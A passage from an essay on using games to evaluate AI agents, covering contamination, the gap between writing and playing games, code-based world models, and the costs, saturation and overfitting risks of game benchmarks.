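Each run meets only part of the standard, which includes the requirement that the game be new to the player. Contamination is likely in Minecraft and Portal, and the agents in both also had data that human players don't see. Lumine 2 played from the screen alone, but it had trained on thousands of hours of recorded play.

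The claim that a model will almost certainly fail in an unseen game is out of date, because the best models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's hidden games without being told the rules. The weaker claim, that language models can't yet learn any popular commercial game from scratch, still stands. AI GameStore comes closest to testing it, because it samples games from the popularity charts much as Togelius proposes, but its low scores come from 2025 models playing two-minute sessions.

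An evaluator could settle the matter by taking ten commercial games on release day, blocking web access, and giving a current model and some human newcomers 30 hours with each game. Both would play from the screen in real time.

### Writing a game and playing one

In NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius notes that a model can write a playable game from one prompt and then be unable to play one. After updating an older game benchmark to include language models, he said that they "absolutely suck" and that all of them fail.

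Agents have since become better at writing code, which is one half of the paradox. Luo and colleagues cite an Anthropic engineer's report that Claude Fable 5.2 built the first version of Saltline, a browser-based first-person shooter, from a single prompt in about eight hours with no human feedback. In *Advice for young researchers* (November 2026), Togelius himself writes that AI agents were mediocre at coding two years earlier and are now in some senses superhuman at it.

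He and his colleagues explain the paradox by treating programming as a game. It has clear rules and well-defined goals, a test or an error message quickly shows whether a move worked, and models have trained on an enormous amount of it. On this view, a model that programs well is another specialist, and there is no reason to expect it to be good at other games.

Connect Four, where two players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, shows the gap between following a game's rules and playing it well, without testing vision or speed. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) had three leading models play ten games each against Monte Carlo tree search, a standard method that tries out many continuations and favors the moves that tend to win. All three models beat an opponent that moved at random every time, so they could follow the rules,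 but none won a game against the search program. They lasted 10.3 moves on average, while perfect play by both sides takes at least 20 moves each.

A capable coding model can write a search program like the one that beat these models. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, 2026) uses this ability by having a language model turn the rules and some sample play into a program that simulates the game. A conventional planner then uses the simulation to choose moves. The combination matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in 9 of 10 games, four of which were new.

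The simulation still has to be accurate in the situations that decide games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) also found that code with search outperformed direct play in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but it showed that a simulation can predict random games accurately and still lead to bad play. Suppose a special move almost never comes up in random play but decides games between good players. A program that omits the move would pass nearly every accuracy check but lose to anyone who knows it.

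As in Tetris, a coding interface closes the gap by changing the task. The model has to describe the game correctly and choose a suitable algorithm, and the computer finds the moves. This is a fair test if the agent will be allowed to write code when deployed, as many agents are. An evaluator learns much less from it about work that nobody can simulate, such as a negotiation, and may learn little beyond what an ordinary programming benchmark would show.

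### The case for games and its limits

Games are cheap compared with most realistic tests. *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026) gives the usual reasons for using them: they are fast, inexpensive and controlled. This is truer of small games than of long ones like Minecraft, where completing enough runs to estimate a success rate can cost thousands of dollars.

Games also let agents fail safely. The Gemini team's players died hundreds of times and did no harm, whereas an evaluator could hardly let an agent lose a company's records even once. But failure without consequences rewards recklessness. An agent that does well by trying everything may be a poor choice for work where the first mistake does serious damage, so an evaluator testing for such work should score the first attempt separately or end the run at the first death.

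People can play the same games, so an agent's score can be compared with a person's, which many benchmarks don't allow. The best objection to this comparison is that designers fit games to human senses and common sense, so part of any human lead comes from that fit and not from intelligence. But offices, websites and kitchens also suit people, so a test with the same bias is reasonable if the agent is going to work in places like these.

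Few tests outside games keep an agent busy for a day and still end in a result that a program can check. But many hours of play can contain only a few hard decisions, with walking and mining in between. Reporting the number of separate problems the agent had to solve would be more informative than reporting the hours played.

A game score's relevance to other work depends on whether that work resembles the game in the respects being tested. Most games don't resemble work with vague goals and slow feedback. A game rarely changes its goal halfway through or leaves the player to guess what a customer wanted, and the player can usually start again. Critics can object that such rules are artificial, but the best counterexample is programming, which also has strict rules and quick feedback and is plainly a useful skill. Artificial rules also let an evaluator change one condition and keep the rest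 fixed.

Saturation is a more practical worry, because a test that every strong model passes can't rank them. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from below 1% to 100% within a year. Designers can keep making new games, as AI GameStore does, but each new set needs new human scores before anyone can compare it with the last. A saturated game can still serve as a minimum requirement.

Tuning a model to the game most weakens the inference from its score to its ability elsewhere, because tuning raises the score without raising the ability behind it. In the *lmgame-Bench* experiment, practice raised one Tetris score from 9.0% to 49.5%, while performance on math didn't change and performance on database queries fell. Keeping the test games secret makes such tuning harder but doesn't prevent it. A more direct safeguard is to also test the agent on a small sample of the work it is meant to do. If a new model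 scores far higher on the game but no higher on the sample, the evaluator should trust the sample.
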